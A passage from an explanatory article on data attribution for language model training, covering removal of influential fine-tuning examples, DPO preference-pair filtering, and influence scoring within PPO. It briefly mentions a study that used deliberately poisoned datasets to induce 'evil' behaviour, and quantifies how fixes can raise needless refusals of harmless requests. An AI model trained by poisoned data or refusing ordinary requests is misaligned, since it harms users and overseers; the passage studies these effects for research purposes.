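*Concept Influence*, another 2026 paper, reports that removing the most influential fine-tuning examples made a model less "evil", as rated by a language model. According to Goodfire, that work used deliberately poisoned datasets. In a poisoned dataset, the behaviour comes from a limited set of examples, so removing them can remove the cause. A behaviour such as bold formatting may come from examples throughout the data, and those that remain after cleaning can still produce it.

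### A narrow fix or a better policy

A large fall in harmful replies doesn't mean the policy has improved overall. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the tests of maths and instruction following could detect damage, but didn't measure whether people would prefer the new policy's answers to ordinary questions. Measuring that would take a win rate on general prompts, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Xiao and Aranguri also removed a much smaller share of the data, probably because they were looking for one specific contrast between responses.

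Fixing one behaviour can also make other answers worse. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, models refused more harmful requests before DPO than after it, but they also refused more harmless ones. Removing the pairs that taught compliance could therefore bring back some needless refusals. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the policy complies with four of them. A 63% reduction would prevent two or three harmful replies. If the same change made the policy refuse an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, it would refuse about five more of them. A developer might accept that trade because a harmful reply can do far more damage than a needless refusal, but the policy's average win rate could fall.

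Fixing many behaviours this way would quickly shrink the dataset. If ten fixes each removed an independent 8% of the pairs, only 43% of the dataset would remain. Swapping labels avoids that loss, but it teaches the policy something new each time, and in OLMo 2 maths performance got worse as more pairs were swapped.

### Attribution inside reinforcement learning

Other methods score the data that a policy trains on during reinforcement learning. In each round, PPO takes a new batch of responses and estimates the advantage of each, which is how much better it scored than expected. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat each prompt and its response as one training record and ask whether learning from it helps the policy in that round.

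They need a target to replace the validation loss. With $\theta_k$ as the policy's parameters at the start of round $k$, their target for language models is

$$f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_{\theta_k}}\big[\hat A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat A$ is the estimated advantage at the end of the response. The target rises when the policy gives more probability to responses that did better than expected. Each record's score is the dot product of two gradients:

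$$I(z) = \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_k),\; \nabla L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta_k, z)\big\rangle.$$

Training increases the objective $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$, so a positive score means the record is helpful. In each round, the method discards records with negative scores and updates the policy on the rest.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the records and cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. The policy reached a higher reward and needed about half as many rounds, so training was roughly four times as fast overall. The team checked the result with a second toxicity detector on different prompts, but that detector appears from its name to have been built for Danish, which would make it unreliable on English text.

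In simple navigation tasks, the most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, such as a positive value for a step away from the goal. In these and similar tasks, dropping records at random did worse than ordinary PPO, so the gains from dropping harmful records didn't come from using less data.

A record can also affect later rounds. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the change in the parameters, $\Delta$, that results from removing one record. For step $j$ of a later round $t$,

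$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the change carries over from one training step to the next. The matrix $B$ describes how a changed policy generates different responses and so trains on different data. In two simulated robot tasks, the full scores had rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects of removing groups of records and retraining, and leaving out $B$ made almost no difference. Scores that left out later steps had correlations of only 0.06 and 0.14. All of these correlations are low, and the comparison covered just two rounds.

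For filtering, Liu and colleagues train for up to five rounds, score all the records, then retrain without the worst ones. On the same toxicity task, this was more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as the single-round method. If the true factors are close to three and two, the single-round method was only about 1.5 times as fast as PPO in their setup, far less than the fourfold speedup Hu and colleagues reported.

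Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, instead estimate how removing a training example would affect the final training reward. Their estimator, RFT-Inf, approximates this by how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all the examples. They report higher rewards and faster convergence. Because the average includes every example, common kinds of example score higher. If 90% of the prompts are chat and 10% are maths, with gradients of equal size that don't overlap, a chat prompt scores nine times as high as a maths prompt, even when each is equally useful for its own subject. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters the policy's responses in a similar way while training on reasoning tasks, and reports significantly better results than standard PPO with less compute.

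None of these methods can find a mislabelled preference pair, because they take the reward as given. If bad labels have led the reward model to overrate answers like the Car2Go one, such an answer gets a positive advantage. A record that makes that answer more likely tends to get a positive score, so the filter keeps it. The toxicity experiments involved no preference pairs, because a fixed classifier supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues describe the selection of preference data for reward models as a separate line of work.

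In principle, one calculation could cover both stages. Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters and $u_t$ the policy update in round $t$. If the sampled responses stay fixed, giving a preference pair $z$ extra weight $\varepsilon$ changes the final policy's parameters by

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_{t} P_t\, \frac{\partial u_t}{\partial \phi}\, \frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon},$$

where $P_t$ carries a change made in round $t$ forward to the end of training. Li and colleagues approximate the last factor, the effect of the pair on the reward model. Liu and colleagues approximate $P_t$. Neither team computes the middle factor, which is the effect of the reward model's parameters on each policy update.
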